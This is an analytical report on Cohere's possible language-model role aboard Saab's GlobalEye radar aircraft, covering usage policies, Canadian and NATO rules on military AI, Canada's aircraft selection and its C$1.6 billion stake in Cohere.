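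Software that detected the gap between what the *Vincennes* crew said and what the ship's sensors showed might have saved those people. This is the best argument for putting a language model on the GlobalEye, where a controller may be talking to several fighters while reports pile up. Dave Ferris, Cohere's head of public-sector business and a former member of the Canadian Armed Forces, told a US Senate subcommittee that people and machines together do "consistently" better than either alone (*Written Testimony of Dave Ferris*, 2025). He cited no study for this, and the students in the flight simulator did worse with their aid.

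Whether AI helps an overloaded crew depends on how often it prevents errors and how often it causes them. The headline figures from DASH 3 don't show this, because they compare the software's plans with humans' plans and leave out the decisions humans make with the software's help. A better test would give the same busy scenarios to crews with and without the model, deliberately include some wrong advice, and score the labels the crews finally chose. It should also cover quiet hours, because a tool that helps a controller with six fighters might well make a bored operator less attentive.

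### What Cohere allows

Cohere's *Usage Policy* has no clause specifically about military work. Cohere last updated the policy in November 2024, a year before the first of its five defence agreements. Two of the policy's prohibitions are hard to reconcile with those agreements.

The first covers "any activities that relate to the production, sale, trafficking, or marketing of weapons". GlobalEye carries radar and countermeasures rather than missiles, so Saab could argue that the clause does not apply. That would be harder to argue for office software for TKMS, which builds submarines. Large customers usually negotiate their own contracts, and Cohere may have agreed different terms with Saab and TKMS, but it has not published any.

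The second prohibition covers activities in which using the software, or its failure, could reasonably be expected to cause death or injury. Cohere exempts "backoffice uses", such as document summarisation, transcription and internal knowledge agents. A language model might do similar tasks for a GlobalEye crew, but work on a radar aircraft on patrol is not back-office work. The same model with the same instructions may summarise a supplier's invoices or reports about a possible attacker, but only an error in summarising the reports is likely to cause a death.

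Cohere would also struggle to enforce its policy. It reserves the right to suspend a customer who breaks the rules, but it would have no remote access to a model on a customer's own computers. It would have to learn of the misuse from somebody else, and could then refuse updates and support or go to court.

In March 2026, Reevely asked Cohere whether it would insist on contracts that keep its tools out of autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. The question was topical because the US government had just turned against Anthropic for refusing to allow that use of its models. Cohere's spokesperson, Kyle Lastovica, did not answer directly. He wrote that Cohere works with "allied government partners" under established legal and oversight systems and expects customers to use its technology accordingly.

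That leaves most of the responsibility with governments. This is defensible, since elected governments should arguably decide how their armed forces fight. But Cohere has not publicly promised to refuse anything that a customer's own law permits, so the public's protection depends on the rules in each country that buys the aircraft.

### What Canada and NATO require

According to Reevely, the Canadian defence department's AI strategy allows minimal human involvement in low-risk uses, but applications involving lethal force "must always retain the human in the loop". A department spokesperson explained that a person can challenge biased data and answer for the decision. The strategy is firmer than Canada's 2017 defence policy, which promised "appropriate human involvement", but the phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify how much time or information the person needs.

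Canada has a more detailed rule for civilian decisions, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It requires federal departments to assess the effects of such systems, check their quality and give people a way to challenge the result. Almost none of this would reach a GlobalEye crew. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists several reasons:

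- The directive applies to the Department of National Defence, but not to the Canadian Armed Forces, which are not a "department" under the relevant law.
- It covers administrative decisions, such as granting a permit or a benefit. Labelling a radar track is unlikely to count as one.
- It leaves out national security systems, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.
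- It leaves out research that has no effect on real cases, so an early trial in a simulator would not count either.

The guide is still relevant to the aircraft because the Canadian government recognises that a summary influences the outcome, at least for benefit claims, and treats it as part of the decision. If software summarises an applicant's file for an official, the directive applies even when the official makes the final choice. The guide's examples also include a "chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action", where "officers" means civil servants. Cohere's policy, by contrast, puts summarising in the low-risk category.

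NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. On the GlobalEye, traceability would mean recording which reports the model used and which version of the model wrote the answer. Governability would mean that the crew could notice strange behaviour and switch the model off without losing the mission system. These requirements are sensible, but they are government commitments and give little guidance on how many errors are acceptable.

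Gupta points out that Canada also carries out legal reviews of new weapons. The person deciding what needs a review might not think of a program that summarises documents as a weapon. Gupta wants Ottawa to publish a directive on military AI with requirements for testing, human control and accountability. Suppliers would have to hand over event logs and model versions when something went wrong. Such a directive could apply to advisory software as well as weapons, so it would cover much of what the weapons reviews might miss.

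Canada's rules would cover only Canada's aircraft, and the United Arab Emirates, which already flies the GlobalEye, is not a member of NATO.

### Where advice becomes targeting

Supporting a decision means giving a person information or options, while choosing a target means deciding what to attack. The distinction is clear for a maintenance tool, which does the first, and for an autonomous weapon, which does the second. An airborne command post falls between them because its crew both works out what is in the sky and directs the fighters that may shoot at it.

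Suppose that a model is given three reports on an unidentified aircraft to summarise, and it leaves out the one about a broken transponder. The operator reads the summary and labels the track "hostile", the operations centre accepts the label, and the fighter controller sends a pilot to intercept. People make every decision, but the model's omission may have influenced the outcome more than anyone on board the surveillance aircraft did.

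The model's role grows if it also suggests the label, and grows further if it ranks tracks by urgency or proposes which fighter should deal with them. The whole task in DASH 2 was matching weapons to targets, and the Air Force still describes that as support. A person can reject the model's suggestions in each case. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told Reevely that the effect on human decision-making may matter as much as the tools. A machine can offer more targets than people have time to assess.

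Leah West, a law and security specialist at Carleton University who has worked on targeting as an officer, argues that the people who approve a strike or give a system freedom to act are responsible, even if they don't know how the system works. This gives commanders good reason to demand evidence before they accept a tool. It helps an operator less, because someone with a minute to decide can't investigate why a model left something out.

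Saab could build stricter limits into the software. It could let the model find and quote reports but never suggest a label, and require the operator to enter a first judgement before seeing any summary. This would slow the crew down a little, which makes the idea less attractive, but it would also make automation bias less likely because operators would have formed a view before reading the model's summary.

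### Critics and Cohere's answer

Public criticism of Cohere's defence work has focused on its choice of partners. In May 2026 several people revived a 2024 report that Cohere was working with Palantir, an American data company whose software helps US immigration officers choose neighbourhoods for deportation raids. In *Cohere says it is not working with Palantir*, McLauchlan (2026) reports Cohere's statement that Palantir was neither a customer nor a partner. Cohere said the two had taken part in a short pilot at a prospective customer's request, which ended in 2024 and earned nothing. McLauchlan also asked how Cohere chooses the companies it works with, but had no answer when the article appeared.

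Cohere's fullest case for defence work is in Ferris's testimony. He described software that sorts and summarises large amounts of material so that people can concentrate on hard cases and strategic judgements. He argued that this helps the United States and its allies keep up with rivals already using AI, but that the armed forces cannot "move fast and break things".

Ferris said national security agencies understandably demand rigorous testing before they use AI in operations, including exercises in which testers try to make it fail. Saab's pilot projects would be a good place to start this testing. Some of the results would have to stay secret, but the companies could publish how often the model left out an important report and how often the crew noticed the omission.

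## Canada's choice of GlobalEye and its stake in Cohere, April to December 2026

Canada chose the GlobalEye nine weeks after Saab signed with Cohere. The prime ministers of Canada and Sweden announced the choice together on 27 May 2026 at CANSEC, an arms show in Ottawa. They did not say how many aircraft Canada would buy or when it would sign a contract, as Jennings notes in *Canada selects GlobalEye for future AEW&C requirement* (2026).

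The government described its decision in two ways that day. The Prime Minister of Canada announced that the country had "entered into negotiations to procure" the aircraft. Stephen Fuhr, the minister responsible for defence procurement, announced only "discussions" with a preferred supplier, and the Government of Canada (2026) added that it was making no commitment to buy. Fuhr's version is closer to the legal position, because Canada could still decide not to buy. Boeing and L3Harris therefore had some reason to keep their offers open.

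Philippe Lagassé, who studies defence procurement at Carleton University, thought politics had decided the outcome. He said in a report carried by Global News that the government's desire to move away from American equipment and build partnerships with Europe "made the GlobalEye the easy choice". In his newsletter, he wrote that the E-7 would have shared an airframe with Canada's P-8A patrol aircraft, and he repeated a rumour that the E-7 also met more of the air force's requirements.

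### Six aircraft, forty aircraft and 3,000 jobs

Several large numbers have attached themselves to the sale, and people easily confuse them.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 6 aircraft | Canada's own fleet | The air force's plan and the September term sheet |
| Up to 10 aircraft | A joint NATO force | Saab, July 2026 |
| At least 40 aircraft | GlobalEyes built in Canada over 15 years, for all buyers | Prime Minister of Canada |
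| 3,000 jobs | Canadian jobs that the GlobalEye work would support | Prime Minister of Canada, as a projection |
| Up to 12,600 jobs | Saab's wider offer, including 72 Gripen fighters | Army Recognition, March 2026 |

The larger job figure in the last two rows, often given as 12,000, includes a fighter purchase that was not part of the May announcement, so the difference between the rows does not mean that Saab's promise shrank by three quarters. Carney's office did not explain how it calculated the 3,000 figure or say whether all those people would be working at the same time.

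Carney's office describes the 40 aircraft as at least a third of the projected fleet, so the government expects Saab to build about 120 GlobalEyes in 15 years, or eight a year. Saab still has seven aircraft on firm order to deliver. If NATO takes ten, Canada six and the Netherlands one, the total would be 24, and Saab would have to sell nearly 100 more to reach 120. It would also have to build them much faster, because its present maximum of three a year would produce only 45 over the period. The tripled rate it is planning would be enough.

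It is also unclear what "built in Canada" means. Bombardier already makes every GlobalEye's jet in the Toronto area, so in one sense the whole fleet is Canadian-built. The promise adds something only if Canadian workers also install the radar and mission equipment, which the government calls "missionization" and says the project "could" bring. The Aviationist's *Canada Begins Talks With Saab For GlobalEye AEW&C Purchase* (2026) reports "at least 40" aircraft, as Carney's office did, but Lagassé writes that "up to 40" may be built in Canada.

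The best news for the production target came on 7 July, when eleven NATO members announced a joint GlobalEye force and Saab said talks would begin on up to ten aircraft. Canada already sends crews to NATO's E-3A fleet, and two GlobalEye fleets could share training and the cost of new software. The joint force also means more aircraft might one day use Cohere's models. But because of it, Saab needs the Canadian order less than it did in March, which doesn't help Canada's negotiating position.

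### What the air force wanted

According to Evertiq's *Saabs GlobalEye uppges inte uppfylla alla kanadensiska krav* (2026), CBC News reported in September that ministers picked the GlobalEye before the air force had finished its operational requirements or sent them to potential suppliers. An air force assessment had found that the current GlobalEye met only a fraction of what the military wanted and would need changes before it was ready for operations.

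One shortcoming is that the main radar on the version offered covers about 300 degrees, while the air force wants 360. If the gap is split evenly between nose and tail, the crew has a 30-degree blind wedge at each end, about 160 km wide at a distance of 300 km (2 × 300 × tan 15°). The crew can uncover these areas by turning, which a patrolling aircraft does often, but an aircraft approaching from straight ahead could stay out of view for a while. Saab says it can add radars in the nose and tail.

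The air force also wants to refuel the aircraft in flight, which matters more in the Arctic than in Sweden. If the patrol area is 2,000 km from the base, an aircraft flying at 900 km/h spends nearly four and a half hours of an eleven-hour flight getting there and back, leaving about six and a half hours on patrol. A tanker could extend the patrol until the crew got too tired. Saab has said it can add refuelling if Canada requires it, though Lagassé notes that this is still in development for the Bombardier jet.

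The other complaints concern the number of crew stations, the communications equipment for working with NORAD, and the radar's range and frequency. The first two matter directly to Cohere because extra crew stations and radios need space, power and cooling, as would a computer running a language model. An air force that is short of crew stations might welcome software that reduces its crew's work, but it would probably want the extra stations first.

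Alan Williams, who once ran equipment purchasing at the defence department, told CBC News that the government didn't need odd detours to speed up the process, and that this one undermined the system and made Canada look amateurish. The Canadian Press reported in September 2026 that the federal Conservatives had asked the auditor general and the parliamentary budget officer to investigate whether the government had followed the proper steps.

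The government has given two answers. Sofiya Sapeha, a spokesperson for the Defence Investment Agency, which handles the purchase, said that no available aircraft met every requirement and that the GlobalEye was the best choice for Canada. That may be true, but it doesn't address Williams's complaint. It is hard to see how officials properly judged which aircraft missed the fewest requirements before the air force had finished its list of them.

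Fuhr gave a better answer, saying that the requirements mattered but were not the only consideration, and that there would be trade-offs everywhere. The government also weighs cost, jobs, industry and foreign relations. This is a reasonable and honest way to choose an aircraft, but it is hard to reconcile with the patrol aircraft decision of 2023, when Justin Trudeau's Liberal government turned Bombardier away because only Boeing had a finished product. In 2026 Carney's government accepted a product that needs new radars and a refuelling system to do what the air force wants.

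Naming a winner early also weakens Canada's bargaining position. Saab can now charge for every change the air force requests, and it knows that ministers have publicly committed to its aircraft. Canada's main protection is that it has signed nothing binding.

### The term sheet, CAE and Cohere

The Defence Investment Agency and Saab signed their term sheet on 25 September. It covers six aircraft with their systems, training and support but does not commit Canada to buy them (Satam, *Canada Advances Negotiations with Saab for GlobalEye*, 2026). The next talks will deal with the aircraft's configuration, presumably including the missing radars and the refuelling system. By early December, neither side had announced a contract.

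The official case for the aircraft does not mention Cohere or artificial intelligence, though Carney's office, Fuhr's announcement and a Government of Canada background document published the same day all name Bombardier. The closest reference came from Carney's office, which said the 3,000 jobs would range from skilled trades to "engineering and compute". If the agreement with Cohere helped Saab win, ministers did not say so, although they were otherwise keen to talk about Canadian technology.

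The omission is only weak evidence, because the government also didn't mention CAE, whose role in the project is much firmer. Saab and CAE signed a teaming agreement for the Canadian programme on the day of the selection, expanding their partnership, according to Shephard Media's *North American appetite for European AEW&C aircraft bolstered as Canada picks GlobalEye*.

Canada already plans to pay for simulators and training, which CAE can provide, but the published plans don't call for a language model. Before Cohere can earn money from Canada's GlobalEyes, somebody has to show that its software is useful on the aircraft or in the hangar, and then Saab or the air force has to budget for it.

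### Cohere's merger and its new money

Cohere became a much bigger company during this period. On 24 April, a month after the Saab agreement, it announced a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German company that also sells AI to governments and businesses that want to keep control of their data. *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (Rieger, 2026) describes the deal as an acquisition by Cohere and reports that it was in its final steps on 29 October. Cohere also bought Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity start-up, in October.

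The merger could help Cohere with Saab's European customers, who may prefer a supplier with engineers nearby, but neither company has linked the merger to the GlobalEye.

On 29 October Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that it hopes will reach C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Cohere (2026) attributes the round to demand for "secure, sovereign AI". Bloomberg reported a valuation of US$20.5 billion, which Dina (2026) explains in *'Frontier fatalism'* leaves out the new money. Including the new money, which could be up to US$5 billion, brings the total to US$25.5 billion, or about C$35.7 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

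The Canadian government agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. If the funding round reaches its target, the full amount would buy about 4.5 per cent of the company (1.6 ÷ 35.7). Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, leads the round, but the government's maximum investment is nearly twice the US$600 million that Schwarz had committed earlier.

It is not clear how much of this money Cohere has received. The company declined to say how much of the C$7 billion investors had committed, and its finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg only that the first close included "most of it". Trinh reported that taxpayers now owned part of Cohere, but the Prime Minister of Canada described a "planned" investment that the government would make in stages. The government has not published the dates or sizes of the payments.

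In return, Cohere made five commitments:

- to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- to spend at least C$1.7 billion on more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- to keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada
- to fund research partnerships and create openings for students and recent graduates
- to go on working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The first two commitments are easy to check, and Cohere has to report regularly on its progress. The C$1.7 billion is slightly more than Ottawa's maximum contribution, though a good part of it will probably go on imported chips. The last two commitments are loose enough that Cohere could meet them with very little effort. None of the five concerns defence, and the government did not mention Saab when it set them out.

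Saab is also missing from the customers Cohere was promoting. Dina lists Bell, Fujitsu, RBC, TD Bank, PwC and TKMS among them, and Trinh adds the Aston Martin racing team. Saab's absence is consistent with there being no announced sale to it. TKMS also began with an exploratory agreement, and it joined the list after making a purchase.

Carney says Canada is investing on a "commercial basis" beside private investors, but the price is high for a commercial investment. Cohere had just passed US$100 million in annualised revenue in August 2025, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*, and had more than US$200 million by the end of that year. Cohere says this revenue grew by over 165 per cent in the year to September 2026. That would put it at roughly US$265 million to US$530 million now, depending on the September 2025 figure. The valuation is roughly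 50 to 100 times annual revenue. Investors have paid such prices for other AI companies, and Schwarz and Nvidia evidently accept this one, but Cohere will have to grow very quickly to justify it.

### Owner, customer and negotiator

Ottawa is negotiating with Saab over an aircraft while buying shares in Saab's AI partner. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a policy group, complained that the government was becoming "the owner, the funder, the customer and the regulator" of the same companies. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, put her complaint to Evan Solomon, the AI minister. Hargreaves was talking about technology companies in general. With the GlobalEye, the government also decides how much credit Saab gets for doing business with Cohere.

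The conflict predates October, since two federal Crown corporations, the Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC) and Export Development Canada, already backed Cohere in September 2025, half a year before it signed with Saab. *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports their involvement. The Public Sector Pension Investment Board, which invests the pensions of federal employees, including members of the armed forces, was also a backer. These investments were smaller than the new stake. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reports that BDC and a Singapore investor put in US$100 million between them. These bodies also make their own investment decisions, whereas the prime minister announced the new stake himself.

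There is no public evidence that any of this influenced the choice of aircraft. The government had many other reasons to prefer the GlobalEye, including its Bombardier jet and the wish to buy less from the United States. Cohere had also not promised Saab exclusive rights, so a minister who wanted to help Cohere could have bought the Aeris X and asked L3Harris to work with the company.

The government's possible financial gain is also too small to be a sensible reason for choosing GlobalEye. If Saab paid Cohere C$10 million for a pilot project and all of it were profit, the government's share would be worth C$450,000. If Saab paid C$10 million every year and investors valued that revenue at 100 times, Cohere's value would rise by C$1 billion and the value of the government's shares by C$45 million, on paper. That is less than 1 per cent of a C$5 billion contract.

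Politics is a stronger reason to worry. Carney said of the investment that "it is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed". The finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Cohere the "poster child" for government investment and expects the state to play a larger part in creating national champions (Nichols, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*). Both men would look foolish if Cohere did badly, and civil servants and Saab's sales staff can see that without being told.

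That pressure could affect several later decisions. Officials might be generous when judging whether Saab's work with Cohere deserves credit under the ITB policy. The air force might feel obliged to accept software that it would have rejected from another supplier. Saab might buy more from Cohere than it needs, to please Canada's negotiators, and recover the cost in the price of the aircraft. Taxpayers would then be paying Cohere through Saab, and their stake would give them at most about 4.5 cents of each dollar Cohere received. Other AI companies, including Canadian ones, would have reason to doubt that they could compete on equal terms.

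The announced safeguards mostly protect the investment. The government is paying in stages, so it can stop paying if Cohere breaks its promises, and private investors are putting in money alongside it, which provides some check on the price. Neither measure helps an air force officer who thinks the software isn't good enough. The Defence Investment Agency leads the talks with Saab and the innovation department runs the ITB policy, so at least two bodies are involved. But the innovation department also awarded Cohere C$240 million in 2025 and uses its software.

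The government could arrange better protection without much difficulty. It could keep the officials who manage its Cohere shares out of the GlobalEye talks, and let the air force test Cohere's software against a rival's and allow it to reject both. It could also publish any ITB credit that Saab earns through Cohere. The terms that Carney announced include none of these measures, though some may already be in place inside the government.

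### The case for buying a stake

A grant gives taxpayers nothing back if the company prospers, and shares do. The government made this argument itself, and Cohere's recent history supports it up to a point. When BDC invested in September 2025, Cohere was worth about US$7 billion. Before the new money it was worth almost three times as much. (The other side of this is that Ottawa is buying most of its shares at the higher price.)

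Solomon also wants to stop promising companies from leaving. Soltys mentions Taalas and Tenstorrent, two chip companies with Canadian roots, as the kind of loss Solomon hopes to prevent. Forster (2026), in *Canada's place at the AI frontier*, reports a similar view among experts. Canadian research shaped modern AI but the biggest developers grew up elsewhere, and the experts still see reason to invest in Canada.

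Canada expects its first radar aircraft in 2037/38 and will presumably fly them for decades. The software on board would need updates and support throughout, and an American buyer could acquire a small Toronto company long before the aircraft retire. A well-funded Cohere that has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada is a safer supplier for a military customer.

Canada may not need C$1.6 billion in shares to do this. It can already review foreign takeovers and block them on national security grounds, whether or not it owns any of the company. With 4.5 per cent of the company, it can't outvote the other owners unless its shares carry special rights, and none have been announced. A promise to keep a headquarters in Canada doesn't stop foreign investors from owning most of the company.

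The government could also have supported Cohere by buying more from it. The maximum investment is almost 600 times the value of the three federal contracts described earlier, which total about C$2.7 million. Contracts would have shown whether departments find the software useful, and Cohere would have had to satisfy those departments to get more. But orders on that scale would have taken years to arrange, and training large models costs money now. The stake makes most sense as a bet that Canada will need a company like Cohere before there are enough Canadian customers to sustain one.

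### How sovereign is Cohere?

Carney justified the investment with the word "sovereign", which the government had used for years without defining it closely. In November 2026 the government defined the term for the AI Compute Access Fund, a C$1 billion programme that helps Canadian companies pay for computing power. According to McIntyre (2026), in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI*, a "sovereign" provider must be incorporated in Canada, Canadian-owned and run from Canada, and must process and store its data there.

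The fund pays up to 80 per cent of the bill for computing from such a provider and up to 50 per cent if the provider is the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company. At those maximum rates, a customer with a C$1 million bill pays C$200,000 in the first case and C$500,000 in the second. A foreign-owned provider would have to charge 60 per cent less than its Canadian rival for the customer to pay the same amount. Previously, the fund paid 67 per cent regardless of ownership, as long as the computers and data stayed in Canada.

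A spokesperson for the innovation department said that the definition applies only to the fund, but that the principle of Canadian control is general. The rules concern companies that rent out computers, while Cohere mainly sells models and software. But they are the closest thing Canada has to an official test, and Cohere gets a mixed result.

| Condition | Cohere |
|---|---|
| Incorporated in Canada | Yes, and it has promised to stay so |
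| Canadian-owned | Uncertain, with more than 60 investors in several countries |
| Run from Canada | Headquarters in Toronto, with a second one in San Francisco |
| Data processed and stored in Canada | Up to the customer; yes if the model runs on the customer's own computers in Canada |

Cohere may well be mostly Canadian-owned, but outsiders can't check because it is a private company and does not publish the size of each investor's stake. Its Canadian investors include Radical Ventures, Inovia Capital, Bell, the pension funds and now the federal government. Its foreign investors include Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce from the United States, Schwarz from Germany, and Prosperity7, a fund belonging to the Saudi oil company Aramco. Schwarz had also invested in Aleph Alpha, so that company's merger with Cohere may increase Schwarz's stake.

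Hardware is a more serious difficulty. Cohere measures the speed of its models on processors designed by Nvidia, an American company, and made mostly in Taiwan. Nvidia is both a shareholder in Cohere and a supplier, so it stands to recover some of its investment when Cohere buys more chips. The American government can restrict exports of these chips wherever Cohere is based. Even the C$240 million award listed in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions* was meant to attract a data centre provider that news outlets widely named as CoreWeave, an American company. Under the November rules, a CoreWeave subsidiary would qualify only for the lower rate.

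How much this matters depends on which risk concerns Canada. If the risk is that a foreign government will order someone to switch the software off or hand over data, on-premises deployment removes most of it, and foreign shareholders make little difference to a copy that is already installed. If the risk is that updates will stop, it matters a good deal who controls the company and where its engineers live, and Canada is better off with Cohere than with an American supplier. If the risk is that Canada won't be able to buy new chips, Cohere is in the same position as nearly everyone else.

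The Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank that welcomed the new definition, wants Ottawa to apply similar conditions to federal contracts in general. That could make it harder for Saab to earn the extra credit it gets for some work by Canadian companies, because a strict ownership test would require Cohere to show that it is Canadian.

Canada also depends on foreign suppliers for the aircraft itself. Carney pointed out that the Bombardier jet has 20 per cent American content. Saab, a Swedish company, wrote the mission system, and the crew can't do its job without it. If Saab stopped supporting that software, a Canadian language model running beside it would be of little use. The Government of Canada says that the purchase "could include meaningful transfer of technology and knowledge". Canada's control of its GlobalEyes will depend more on whether its engineers may repair and change the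 mission system on their own than on who owns shares in Cohere. Canada can still negotiate for that right.
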